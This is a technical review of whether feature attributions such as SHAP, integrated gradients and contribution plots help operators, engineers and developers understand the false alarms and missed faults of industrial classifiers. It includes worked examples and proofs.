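# Feature attributions for false positives and false negatives in industrial classifiers: are explanations of wrong predictions useful to operators?

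## Industrial classifiers, their errors and feature attributions

An industrial classifier is a program that uses sensor readings or images to sort machines or products into sound and faulty ones. Chemical plants, electronics factories and truck fleets use such programs to catch faults before they cause breakdowns and defects before they reach customers. Most of these programs learn their sorting rule from past data, and the rule is usually too complicated for a person to follow. Developers therefore often attach a feature attribution to each prediction, which is a set of numbers, one per input, showing how much each input moved the prediction away from a reference value. Someone who receives an alarm about a pump can then see, for example, that it came mostly from the vibration reading.

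The software produces an attribution for a classifier's wrong predictions just as it does for the correct ones. Whether those attributions help anybody depends on how often the predictions people read are wrong, and on what those people are trying to do.

### Three classifiers at work

*AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the simplest cases, an alarm for a large centrifugal pump at a petrochemical plant in the Gulf region. Its models use five sensors (vibration, temperature, flow, pressure and electrical current) to classify each reading as normal, early warning or critical alert. The real recordings contained no critical readings, so the team simulated them by moving one sensor's value at a time roughly 15–35% past its engineering limit. They labelled the readings using limits on the same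 five sensors, without inspecting the pump to confirm the labels. Two of the three models scored close to 100%, but this mostly shows that they learned the limits and is weak evidence about real pump faults.

In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) studied a harder problem, the Tennessee Eastman process, a 1993 benchmark model of a chemical plant. They trained a neural network to recognise faults from a standard list of 20. Its inputs are 41 measurements, such as reactor temperature, and 12 quantities that the control system adjusts, such as cooling-water flow. The control system reacts to faults, and for most of them its countermeasures affect the reactor, so reactor temperature and cooling can shift even when the fault began elsewhere.

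*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes how circuit boards are usually inspected. After soldering, an optical inspection machine photographs each board, measures properties such as displacement, and flags any soldering spot outside the limits that a test engineer has set. The flagged boards go straight to an operator at a manual station, who checks them again. Pfab and Rothering, who both work at Siemens, tested a second classifier between the machine and the operator, meant to clear the machine's false alarms.

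### Why most alarms are false

A confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes of predicting whether a machine is failing or sound. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 pumps, of which 100 are failing. Its classifier detects 90% of the failing pumps and raises an alarm on 5% of the sound ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failing pumps | 90 true alarms | 10 misses (false negatives) |
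| 9,900 sound pumps | 495 false alarms (false positives) | 9,405 correctly passed |

Of the 585 alarms the operators receive, 495, or about 85%, concern pumps with nothing wrong. If the software explains every alarm, the same share of the explanations operators read are explanations of errors. The classifier need not be bad for this to happen. Sound pumps outnumber failing ones 99 to 1, so flagging 5% of the sound pumps produces more alarms than flagging 90% of the failing ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for even half of the alarms to be true.

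Recall is the share of real faults that raise an alarm, here 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that concern a real fault, here 15%. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is 95%, but a program that never raised an alarm would score 99%. The third model of Alghtus and colleagues reached 94–95% accuracy while detecting almost none of the abnormal readings. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy for this reason. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faulty and sound cases, so a program that never raises an alarm scores only 50%. But the pump classifier in the table still scores 92.5% despite its 495 false alarms. Precision is the measure closest to what an operator experiences.

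The classifier gives each pump a score, and the software raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer failing pumps but flags more sound ones. Recorded failures are scarce, so developers often set the threshold from normal data. Wankhede, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this for a laboratory oil pump in *In-Situ Fault Detection of Submerged Pump Impellers Using Encapsulated Accelerometers*, using percentiles of the scores from normal operation. A threshold at the 95th percentile will flag roughly one normal reading in twenty by construction. The early-warning limit in the Gulf pump study works this way, and it flagged 35 to 37 readings per sensor in data where no sensor crossed its engineering limit.

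Money is another reason to set thresholds low. A single pump outage can cost millions of dollars in lost production, as Wankhede and colleagues point out, and a wasted inspection costs far less. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) shows the effect in Scania trucks. The scoring rules for its data set a penalty of 200 to 500 points for passing a worn component as healthy and 7 to 10 for a false alarm. If any predicted wear counts as an alarm, the best model caught 128 of the 142 test trucks that had a component nearing failure, but it also flagged 3,147 of the 4,903 healthy trucks, so about 96% of its alarms were false. Dimidov and colleagues concede that this many false positives turn the scheme into a kind of preventive maintenance, in which trucks go in for service whatever their condition.

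Most alarms on circuit-board lines are also false. In the data that Pfab and Rothering used, a program that always answered "false call" was right 99.2% of the time, because fewer than one flag in a hundred marked a real defect. Rao, Heidary and Williams (2023) analysed another production line in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning*. The inspection machine there flagged about 0.4% of six million pins, and the human inspector judged only about 4% of the flagged pins defective. A second operator with a microscope then cleared about a fifth of the pins the inspector had rejected, so the human verdicts that separate true alarms from false ones also contain errors.

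Misses are a different problem because no alarm prompts anyone to check them. In *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023), Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues observe that people rarely need explanations for normal cases. That is a reasonable rule for designing screens, but a miss looks like a normal case until the machine breaks. The 10 missed pumps are among 9,415 that raised no alarm, and an operator has no reason to open an explanation for any of them. For the circuit-board line, Pfab and Rothering note that once a second classifier clears boards without a human check, the factory stops producing the labels that would reveal the misses. Their two best models met a target of at most 1% missed defects on the test data, averaged over repeated runs. On boards from later weeks or months of the same data set, the average miss rates ranged from 5% to 15%.

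### What an attribution looks like on a screen

If a pump's failure score is 0.80 and the average pump scores 0.10, an attribution divides the difference among the sensors, perhaps +0.50 for vibration, +0.25 for temperature and −0.05 for flow. The input with the largest number, here vibration, is the dominant feature. Attributions for sensor data are usually shown as a bar chart. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) shows one with orange bars for inputs that pushed the prediction towards "faulty" and blue bars for inputs that pushed it away. For images, the inputs are pixels, and a heatmap colours the regions that counted most. Factory workers at Siemens used such a display in an experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues,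 2024). The screen showed a quality score from 0 to 100 and a heatmap of where the suspected defect lay, next to a picture of a faultless product.

Three methods produce most of the attributions discussed here. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple model to the results. Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, moves gradually from a baseline input to the actual one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each input along the way. SHAP is by far the most common in maintenance work, according to a review of 102 papers by Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024), also titled *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*.

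The choice of attribution method can change which input ranks highest. Gravanis and colleagues applied SHAP and integrated gradients to the same chemical-plant network. For a fault in the reactor's cooling water, both methods highlighted the same three variables, but SHAP ranked reactor temperature first and integrated gradients ranked cooling-water flow first. For a fault in the composition of a feed stream, SHAP highlighted the compressor's work and the separator's cooling-water temperature, while integrated gradients highlighted two variables of the reactor's cooling system. None of these four variables measures composition. The network recognised both faults with 99% accuracy, so the methods disagreed on predictions that were nearly all correct.

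Published plots also tend to combine correct and incorrect predictions. Dimidov and colleagues used SHAP to show which inputs push a truck towards each wear class, and found that the recorded time in service had the most influence. Their plots cover all trucks together, so a fleet manager could not learn from them why the model put 2,928 healthy trucks in the most urgent class.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

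An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces a person. Neither property determines whether the prediction is correct, meaning that it matches the true state of the machine or product.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a defect detector that made correct predictions with plausible heatmaps but relied partly on irrelevant image detail. The detector scores a product image by its distance from images of defect-free products. It found defects well, and its heatmaps lay mostly on the real defect, with some weight scattered over the background. An inspector would probably have been satisfied that the detector was responding to the defect, but this was only partly true. When the researchers broke the score down by fineness of detail as well as by pixel, they found that the scattered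 part came mostly from very fine detail unrelated to defects. This reliance led to errors when they switched to a better method of resizing the images, which smooths out fine detail, and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%.

The attribution for a false alarm can be both faithful and plausible even though the machine has no fault. Suppose a vibration sensor works loose on a healthy pump and reads 7 mm/s. The classifier raises an alarm, and vibration receives the largest attribution. This attribution is faithful because vibration did drive the score, and plausible because worn bearings do make pumps vibrate.

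### Who reads the explanation, and for what

The people who might use an attribution have different jobs. An operator sees the prediction while working and has to act on it, often quickly. The Siemens experiment, for example, allowed 35 minutes for 200 images, or about ten seconds each. An engineer diagnoses the equipment and has drawings, instruments and more time. A developer maintains the model and can change its data, inputs or threshold.

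Most attribution methods suit developers best. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of systems that involve factory workers, reports that data scientists can read SHAP and LIME outputs but operators can rarely act on them. In its example, a fatigue monitor for workers, SHAP identified a chest sensor's angular velocity and maximum heart rate as the main predictors, but the dashboard offered no way to turn them into an instruction for a workstation. One example does not establish how general the problem is. *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026) provides a little supporting evidence. Developers and factory workers rated the same written explanations, and the developers' ratings were higher and more uniform. Some workers stumbled over unexplained technical terms. However, clarity ratings do not show whether a worker would catch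 a wrong prediction.

Explaining a wrong prediction could be useful in three ways. First, it could help the operator notice that the prediction is wrong. With the loose sensor, an operator might see that vibration accounts for the whole alarm while temperature and current contribute nothing, and doubt it. This is the hardest use, because the operator does not yet know the truth, and a plausible attribution may encourage overreliance, the acceptance of a wrong prediction. The operator could also check the prediction by looking at the raw readings or waiting. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a plant operator who has a spare pump ready and ignores a replacement alert to find out whether the prediction holds. An attribution is worth showing only if it adds something to these checks.

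The engineer is mainly responsible for finding out why a prediction was wrong, and usually starts once somebody suspects an error. A dominant feature suggests where to look but doesn't identify the cause. In Maged and colleagues' example of an overheating cutting machine, the explanation attributes the alarm to temperature, but someone still has to find out whether the thermostat, the coolant or a clogged nozzle is to blame. After a false alarm, the engineer also has to check the sensor itself or, in image inspection, look for dust and changes in lighting, which Senoner and colleagues mention as sources of wrong predictions. Pashami and colleagues argue that feature importance, the most popular kind of explanation, meets none of the needs people have when they plan a repair, and they warn that the explanation method can itself be wrong.

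The remaining use of these explanations is to help repair the model or the sensor. Pashami and colleagues describe a factory where all the recorded faults happened to occur in winter. A model trained on that record may rely on outdoor temperature and fail to predict the same fault in summer. The operator would then get no alarm and no attribution chart. A developer could find the flaw months earlier in the attributions for correct winter alarms.

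## What an attribution measures when the prediction is wrong

Neither SHAP nor integrated gradients uses the true state of the machine, so a false alarm gets the same explanation as a true alarm with the same readings.

### The formulas

SHAP takes its formula from game theory, where a Shapley value is one player's share of what a group earned together. Here the players are the inputs and the earnings are the classifier's output. Call the classifier *f*, the readings from one pump *x*, and the number of inputs *M*. For any set *S* of inputs, let *f*ₓ(*S*) be the output one would expect from knowing only the readings in *S*. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, define the attribution of input *i* as

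$$\phi_i(f,x)=\frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left(f_x(P_i^R\cup\{i\})-f_x(P_i^R)\right)$$

The sum runs over every order *R* in which the inputs could be revealed, and *P* is the set of inputs that come before *i* in that order. Each term is the change in the expected output when *i* is added to *P*, and the formula averages those changes. Five sensors have 120 possible orders, but the 53 inputs of the Tennessee Eastman model have more than 10⁶⁹, so software usually samples the orders. For models built from decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a faster method that gives the exact values.

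Integrated gradients needs a baseline input *x′*, such as a black image or a typical set of readings. For a neural network *F*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to input *i* along that line, and the first factor is how far input *i* moves.

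Because of that first factor, a pixel that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero. In image inspection with a black baseline, a black pixel therefore gets no credit, even if the network responded to a dark scratch. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, found this bias in a network that classifies small photographs. Dark pixels received little attribution with an all-black baseline, but a large share when the team averaged over 1,000 training images as baselines.

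Integrated gradients and SHAP can also disagree when both are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. The baseline is 0 for both, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values, the first input is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the whole output of 1. SHAP gives each input ½, because whichever input changes second raises the minimum from 0 to 1. Differences like those Gravanis and colleagues found between the two methods may come from the definitions alone.

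Both methods do share a property called additivity. The baseline output plus all the attributions equals the model's output:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

The feature attributions and a base value, φ₀, add up exactly to the model's score. In SHAP, φ₀ is the model's average output, and in integrated gradients it is the output at the baseline input. If a score is too high, these numbers include the excess, but neither method shows which part of them it is.

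None of the three formulas uses the present pump's true label, meaning whether it really is failing, although the labels of past pumps shaped *f* during training. Lundberg and colleagues prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three desirable properties, all of which concern the model's output. They also asked 33 people to divide the blame for a made-up "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache, and the Shapley values nearly matched the participants' consensus. This is some evidence that people find the method's way of dividing a score natural, but not that the score is right.

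For models that predict a quantity, Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME give the same attributions whether they explain the prediction *f*(*x*) or its error *f*(*x*) − *y*, where *y* is the true value. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) proves this and calls the three methods "deviation-agnostic". Each term in the Shapley formula is a difference between two outputs, so subtracting *y* from both changes nothing. Integrated gradients depends only on how the output changes with the inputs, which *y* doesn't affect. LIME fits a linear model around the case, and subtracting *y* shifts the height of that model without changing its slopes.

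Their own alternative does use *y*. It finds the small change to the input readings that would make the observed outcome most likely, and each input's attribution is the size of its change. They tested it on predictions of a building's energy use, where a meter soon provides the true value, but fault classifiers usually have no instrument that does this.

### A false alarm in numbers

Many classifiers compute their score as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%. Log-odds suit attributions because adding them corresponds to multiplying the odds. Suppose a pump alarm has this explanation:

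| | Log-odds | Effect on the odds of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −4.0 | start at 0.018 to 1 |
| Vibration | +3.2 | × 24.5 |
| Bearing temperature | +1.9 | × 6.7 |
| Motor current | −0.3 | × 0.74 |
| Flow | −0.1 | × 0.90 |
| Total | +0.7 | 2.0 to 1 |

Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.67, which raises an alarm if the threshold is 0.5. Two pumps could both have exactly the numbers in the table, but for different reasons. One has a damaged bearing, which vibrates and runs hot. The other has an undamaged bearing, but its accelerometer (the vibration sensor) has worked loose, and the bearing is warm because the afternoon is hot.

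The operator can't tell from the attribution which pump this is. The software computes the attribution from the readings and the model, so it adds no measurement that the classifier lacked. The operator can add knowledge from outside the inputs, such as the weather or whether somebody worked on the sensor that morning. The attribution may help by directing attention to the readings worth checking, but a plain list of abnormal readings might work just as well, so the attribution needs to be tested against such a list.

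Identical readings are the extreme case. False alarms as a group may well have different readings from true alarms, in which case their attributions can also differ on average.

The example also shows a problem with looking only at the dominant feature. Vibration has the largest attribution, but without temperature's contribution the total would be −1.2, which gives a probability of 0.23 and no alarm. This subtraction is only a rough guide, because changing one reading can alter the attributions of the others. An operator who saw only vibration on the screen would check the accelerometer and would not be told about the hot afternoon, which was just as necessary for the false alarm.

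### A miss in numbers

Another pump does have a damaged bearing. The baseline is again −4.0. Vibration contributes +2.8 and bearing temperature +0.5, while motor current contributes −0.6 and load −1.0. The total is −2.3, a probability of 0.09, so the classifier labels the pump normal.

Vibration is again the dominant feature, and this time it points to the real fault. The classifier still missed the damage, partly because current and load cancelled more than half of vibration's contribution. For a miss, these offsetting inputs are the informative part of the explanation. The negative value for load might mean that healthy pumps in the training data also vibrated at this load, so the classifier learned to discount vibration there. An engineer could then check whether the load reading was right and whether the discount is too large. A chart that showed only the inputs that raised the score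 would omit both current and load.

The offsets account for only part of the miss, because without them the total would still be −0.7, a probability of 0.33, which is below the 0.5 threshold. The largest number in the explanation is the baseline, which is low mainly because faults were rare in the training data. The miss also depends on the threshold, which no attribution formula contains. A plant that raised alarms at 5% would have caught this pump. If the damage affects only something that no sensor measures, the attributions may all be close to zero, leaving the engineer nothing to follow up.

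The choice of reference group can also hide an offset. Chen and colleagues explained a mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man using two reference groups. His age and sex mattered a great deal when he was compared with the general population, but when he was compared with other older men, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. Similarly, comparing the missed pump only with pumps under the same load would shrink load's attribution towards zero, leaving the engineer with no hint that the classifier discounts vibration at that load.

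A false negative raises no alarm, so hardly anyone sees its explanation in time. In the usual procedure that Idé and Abe describe, the software computes an attribution only if the anomaly score is high enough.

An operator sees the explanation of a false alarm before knowing that the alarm is false. An engineer is more likely to open the explanation of a miss after the pump has broken down, by which time they know the prediction was wrong. They can then use the explanation to work out what went wrong, provided that the plant kept the readings and the version of the model that scored them.

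Even an engineer who knows the machine's true condition may struggle to interpret an odd-looking attribution chart. Suppose the explanation had given most of the weight to flow, which has little to do with bearings. The classifier might have relied on flow, or the attribution method might have assigned the credit badly, which can happen when inputs are correlated. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a faulty model from a faulty attribution method. They therefore chose their method by its mathematical properties, but an engineer can't use those properties to determine what caused a particular error.

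### Explaining the error instead of the output

Loss attribution does use the true label. A loss measures how wrong a prediction was. The usual loss for a classifier is log loss, −ln of the probability that the classifier gave to the true state. It is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Loss attribution divides the loss among the inputs, so a positive value means that the input made the prediction worse, and a negative value means that the input improved it. The cancellation that Idé and Abe proved doesn't occur here, because log loss does not subtract the label from the output.

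Chen and colleagues use a rule that makes the role of the label visible. For each reference case, an input's loss attribution equals its ordinary attribution multiplied by the change in loss and divided by the change in output. Applying this to the pump alarm, with a single reference pump at −4.0, gives the following:

| | Ordinary attribution | Loss attribution if the bearing is sound | Loss attribution if the bearing is damaged |
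|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | +3.2 | +0.74 | −2.46 |
| Bearing temperature | +1.9 | +0.44 | −1.46 |
| Motor current | −0.3 | −0.07 | +0.23 |
| Flow | −0.1 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| Sum | +4.7 | +1.09 | −3.61 |

The two pumps had identical explanations before, and now every sign is reversed. For a single case this adds little, because each loss column is the ordinary column multiplied by a constant. An engineer who knew the truth could have read the same ranking off the ordinary chart. With many reference cases, the constant varies and the ranking can shift. The method becomes useful when a developer averages over many cases and finds that an input that normally reduces the loss has started to increase it.

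Lundberg and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring on hospital scheduling. Their model predicted how long a patient would spend in the operating room, using 2,185 inputs and records of 147,000 procedures from two hospitals. They trained it on the first year of data and ran it on the next three years to simulate deployment. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap did not visibly change the model's overall error, because those rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures. But in a plot of the loss attributed to the "room 6" input, the values clearly moved from negative to positive at the swap. Monitoring the inputs might also have missed the error, since swapping two equally busy rooms leaves the input statistics unchanged. A technician could cause a similar error in a factory by reconnecting two accelerometers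 the wrong way round.

The team knew which rooms it had swapped, so this part of the test doesn't show that anyone would have picked out the right plot among 2,185. The problems the team had not planted are better evidence. A spike in the loss for general anaesthesia led them to a broken link in one hospital's records, which had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures. The loss for a heart procedure, atrial fibrillation ablation, rose gradually, and the hospital's records showed that new catheters and staffing changes had made the procedure shorter. In both cases the developers learned from the plot which input to investigate, but had to go back to the hospital to find the cause. The study replayed old records, and its model predicted a duration rather than a class, so it supports the idea for factory classifiers only indirectly.

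Chen and colleagues later trained a model to predict deaths from health surveys, then converted body weight from kilograms to pounds in the last two survey rounds to simulate a unit error. Ordinary attributions kept roughly their usual shape, so the error would have been hard to spot. Loss attributions revealed it among the people who died, because the inflated weights had led to many wrong predictions. The error was not clearly visible among the survivors, because the model treated higher weight as protective and the inflated weights only made its correct predictions of survival more confident. By the same reasoning, a sensor fault that lowers a pump's failure score would show up mainly in the loss for failing pumps, and a plant has few of those.

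### Labels that arrive late or never

*Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*, a notebook in the SHAP documentation, recommends loss attribution for debugging and monitoring, and notes that it "requires passing the labels". An operator facing an alarm cannot use the method, because the label is what the operator is trying to find out. It is useful to developers, and sometimes to engineers who review a failure afterwards.

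Developers often have to wait for labels too. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that in many fields labels are late or incomplete. Practitioners instead measure how much the inputs have changed, but these measures correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance.

In maintenance, the missing labels are also mostly for false negatives, because a plant inspects the pumps that raised alarms. Loss attribution on the inspected pumps could show which inputs cause false alarms, but it would include no false negatives.

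Recording every pump without an alarm as sound would be worse than leaving the gap. With the correct label, the rule above gives the missed pump a loss attribution of +0.95 for load and −2.67 for vibration, which correctly identifies load as one of the inputs that caused the error. If the plant records the pump as sound, load gets −0.05 and vibration +0.13. A developer would then see vibration as a small source of error, although it was the best evidence of the damage.

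Recent work has made loss attribution easier to compute. The *qshap* package (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) divides squared error exactly among the inputs of gradient-boosted trees, a popular type of model for tabular data. For a single tree, an input's credit for reducing the error in one case is 2*y*·*T*₁ − *T*₂, where *T*₁ is the ordinary SHAP value and *T*₂ is the SHAP value of the squared output. The label *y* enters only as a multiplier of *T*₁, so the same ordinary attribution can count for or against an input depending on the true label. The package is a general tool for developers, intended mainly for dividing a model's overall fit among its inputs.

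*DriftGuard* (2026), a monitoring framework for supply-chain forecasts, instead diagnoses errors by comparing average SHAP values before and after a change in the data. It treats the inputs whose values rose most as the drivers of increased error. But these are attributions of the forecast, so they can't distinguish a harmful change from a correct response. If a wet month increases umbrella sales, the attribution for rainfall will rise even though the forecast is accurate. Methods that monitor models without labels, such as the one in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), avoid the wait for true outcomes, but a developer still needs some of them to confirm that the model has become less accurate.

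## Proofs and simulations: whether the top-ranked variable is the faulty one

In a simulation, researchers don't have to wait for labels. They can add an error to one sensor, compute the explanation, and check whether that sensor gets the largest attribution. If the simulated machine is otherwise sound, any alarm is a false alarm about the machine, and a good explanation would lead the engineer to the bad sensor.

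Process engineers have tested for decades whether the top-ranked variable in a contribution plot, an older form of feature attribution, is the faulty one. Their results partly apply to SHAP and integrated gradients.

### Contribution plots

A contribution plot explains an alarm raised by a statistical model of normal operation. The usual model is principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns, or components, in how a plant's variables normally move together. For example, flow, pressure and motor current might all rise with a pump's load, so one component could describe most of the variation in all three.

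The engineer first rescales every variable to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a new set of readings *x*, the software then finds the closest set of values that fits the components. The residual *e*ᵢ is the difference between the reading of variable *i* and its fitted value. The squared prediction error adds up the squared residuals:

$$\mathrm{SPE}=\sum_i e_i^2$$

An alarm goes off when this total passes a limit. Contribution plots need no examples of past faults, which helps explain why *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) calls them by far the most popular way to look for the cause of such an alarm.

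Engineers can divide the squared prediction error among the variables in more than one way. The complete contribution of a variable is its squared residual, *e*ᵢ². The partial contribution is the reading times the residual, *x*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, so it is zero when the variable is at its average. The reconstruction-based contribution is how much the squared prediction error would fall if the engineer replaced that variable's reading with the best-fitting value. It equals *e*ᵢ²/*c*ᵢ, where *c*ᵢ is the residual of variable *i* when it alone moves by one unit.

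Suppose three sensors normally rise and fall together, and the model has one component with equal loadings, meaning that all three variables have the same weight in it. The fitted value for each sensor is then simply the mean of the three readings. If sensor 1 is off by *f* and the others are at their averages, the mean is *f*/3 and the residuals are 2*f*/3, −*f*/3 and −*f*/3. If sensors 1 and 2 are both off by *f*, the mean is 2*f*/3 and the residuals are *f*/3, *f*/3 and −2*f*/3. The contributions, in units of *f*², are:

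| Contribution | One sensor off: (*f*, 0, 0) | Two sensors off: (*f*, *f*, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4/9, 1/9, 1/9 | 1/9, 1/9, 4/9 |
| Partial | 2/3, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Reconstruction-based | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |

With one bad sensor, all three formulas rank it first. The complete and reconstruction-based formulas still assign some contribution to the healthy sensors, because the bad reading pulls the mean away from them. Engineers call this smearing. With two bad sensors, smearing makes these two formulas rank the healthy sensor first, so an engineer who followed the chart would take apart the only working sensor. Partial contributions avoid the mistake here because the healthy sensor's reading equals its average.

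But the readings (*f*, *f*, 0) could also have a different cause. Perhaps the pump's load really rose, so that all three sensors should read *f*, and sensor 3 is stuck at its average. In that case, the complete and reconstruction-based contributions correctly rank sensor 3 first, and the partial contributions are wrong. Because the readings are identical in both cases, no formula that uses only the readings and the model can be right in both. One stuck sensor may well be more likely than two sensors that drift by the same amount at the same time, but none of the formulas includes this knowledge about sensors.

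### What the proofs guarantee

*Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008) proves that when one sensor's error is so large that the other readings hardly matter, that sensor's reconstruction-based contribution is at least as large as any other sensor's. Complete contributions have no such guarantee, however large the error.

Their counterexample has three variables whose residuals always lie along a single direction. Suppose the squared weights of the variables in that direction are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third sensor is off by *f*. The complete contributions are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 times *f*², so the healthy first sensor scores six times as high as the faulty third. The reconstruction-based contributions are 0.1 times *f*² for all three. This satisfies the guarantee, since no healthy sensor scores higher than the faulty one, but three equal contributions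 do not show which sensor is faulty.

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues note that partial contributions have the same guarantee for a single large error, but that none of the three formulas has one for two bad sensors. Partial contributions can be negative, so if two bad sensors have weights of opposite sign, the contribution of one can fall below zero and rank below that of a healthy sensor at its average.

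Alcala and Qin also point out that contributions are uneven even when nothing is wrong, because some variables normally have larger residuals than others. When a normal reading exceeds the limit by chance and causes a false alarm, the tallest bar in the contribution chart will often belong to a variable that is always poorly fitted. They derive a normal range for each reconstruction-based contribution, which could show that a tall bar is nothing unusual. However, they warn against using these ranges to pick out the faulty variable, because smearing can push healthy variables outside them as well.

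### Simulated sensor faults

Most real errors are not overwhelmingly large, so Alcala and Qin also simulated 2,000 single-sensor faults of random size in a process with six variables. The squared prediction error detected 78.4% of them. Among the detected faults, complete contributions ranked the faulty sensor first 78.3% of the time, and reconstruction-based contributions did so 90.9% of the time. These figures rose to 95.3% and 97.9% when they computed contributions to a combined index that also measures how far the readings lie from average along the components. So with one bad sensor and a well-chosen index, the top-ranked variable is usually the faulty one.

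The results for two bad sensors are much worse. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues simulated a similar process, with six variables driven by three hidden factors, and generated 3,000 faulty samples for each error size. They compared the contributions with a simpler method that ranks variables by how many standard deviations each lies from its average, which is close to a plain list of abnormal readings.

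For small errors in one sensor, partial and reconstruction-based contributions to the squared prediction error did better than the plain ranking. A small error can break the normal relationship between sensors while each reading still looks ordinary, and the component model detects this. For large errors in one sensor, all three methods approached 100%. When two sensors were faulty, the plain ranking did better overall than any of the contributions, and partial contributions came closest. Complete contributions to the squared prediction error identified the faulty sensors in no more than 7% of cases, whatever the size of the error. Picking two of the six sensors at random would succeed 6.7% of the time, if a correct answer means that both faulty sensors rank above the four healthy ones.

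The test does favour the plain ranking, because the researchers created every fault by adding an offset to a reading, and the plain ranking measures how far each reading is from its average. When two sensors were faulty, their offsets were always equal and in the same direction, which is the pattern that causes trouble in the three-sensor example. A fault that leaves a sensor stuck at its average while the process moves would favour the contributions instead. Even so, two sensors that share a faulty power supply or a wrong calibration could easily drift together, and a method that does no better than chance in that case is a poor basis for deciding which part to replace.

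Accuracy also depends on the number of components in the model. The simulated process had three hidden factors, and models with two or four components found single faults less often than a model with three. In a real plant nobody knows the correct number, so two engineers could choose different numbers and get different top-ranked variables from the same data.

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues advise engineers to use contributions only when the components have a clear physical meaning, which they say is rare. If one component clearly represents heat exchange, for instance, an engineer can check how far it has moved and investigate its variables as a group. Otherwise, they recommend using the component model to detect a fault and then checking the individual readings to locate it.

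### SHAP with correlated inputs

When SHAP or integrated gradients is used to explain the squared prediction error, with every reading at its average as the baseline, the result is exactly the older partial contributions. This is because the squared prediction error contains products of two variables, and both methods split each product equally between the two. Neither method can therefore resolve the case of (*f*, *f*, 0), since both would give zero to sensor 3 whether it was healthy or stuck.

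To explain a learned classifier, SHAP has to estimate the classifier's expected output when only some of the readings are known. There are two common ways to fill in the missing readings. Marginal SHAP, also known as interventional SHAP, takes them from past cases chosen at random. Conditional SHAP takes them only from past cases that match the known readings. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent, but readings from the same machine rarely are.

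Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) prove in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that both versions of SHAP have problems with correlated inputs. The paper is about malware, but the proofs are general. Marginal SHAP builds combinations of input values that never occur. For example, it could combine the vibration of a pump at full load with the motor current of an idling one. The training data contain no such pump, so the classifier's score for it may be meaningless, but that score still enters the attribution.

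Conditional SHAP avoids impossible pumps, but it can give credit to an input that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier uses only bearing temperature, although motor current is also among its inputs. For two inputs, Mohseni and colleagues show that the attribution of the unused one is

$$\phi_{\text{unused}}=\tfrac12\left(\text{average score of cases with this reading}-\text{average score of all cases}\right)$$

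If the average pump scores 0.10 and pumps with this motor current average 0.30, current gets an attribution of +0.10. If pumps with the same current at another plant average 0.04, perhaps because only newly overhauled pumps run that hard there, current gets −0.03. The sign of the attribution changes even though the classifier and the readings are the same.

The unused input can even rank first. Suppose this pump scores 0.40, and pumps with the same current average 0.60. Current then gets +0.25 and bearing temperature only +0.05, although temperature alone determined the score. A developer looking for the cause of the false alarm would investigate an input the model does not use. An engineer might still find the chart useful, since it shows that pumps with this current tend to score high. But both need to know which version of SHAP the chart shows and which plant's data the software used to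 compute it.

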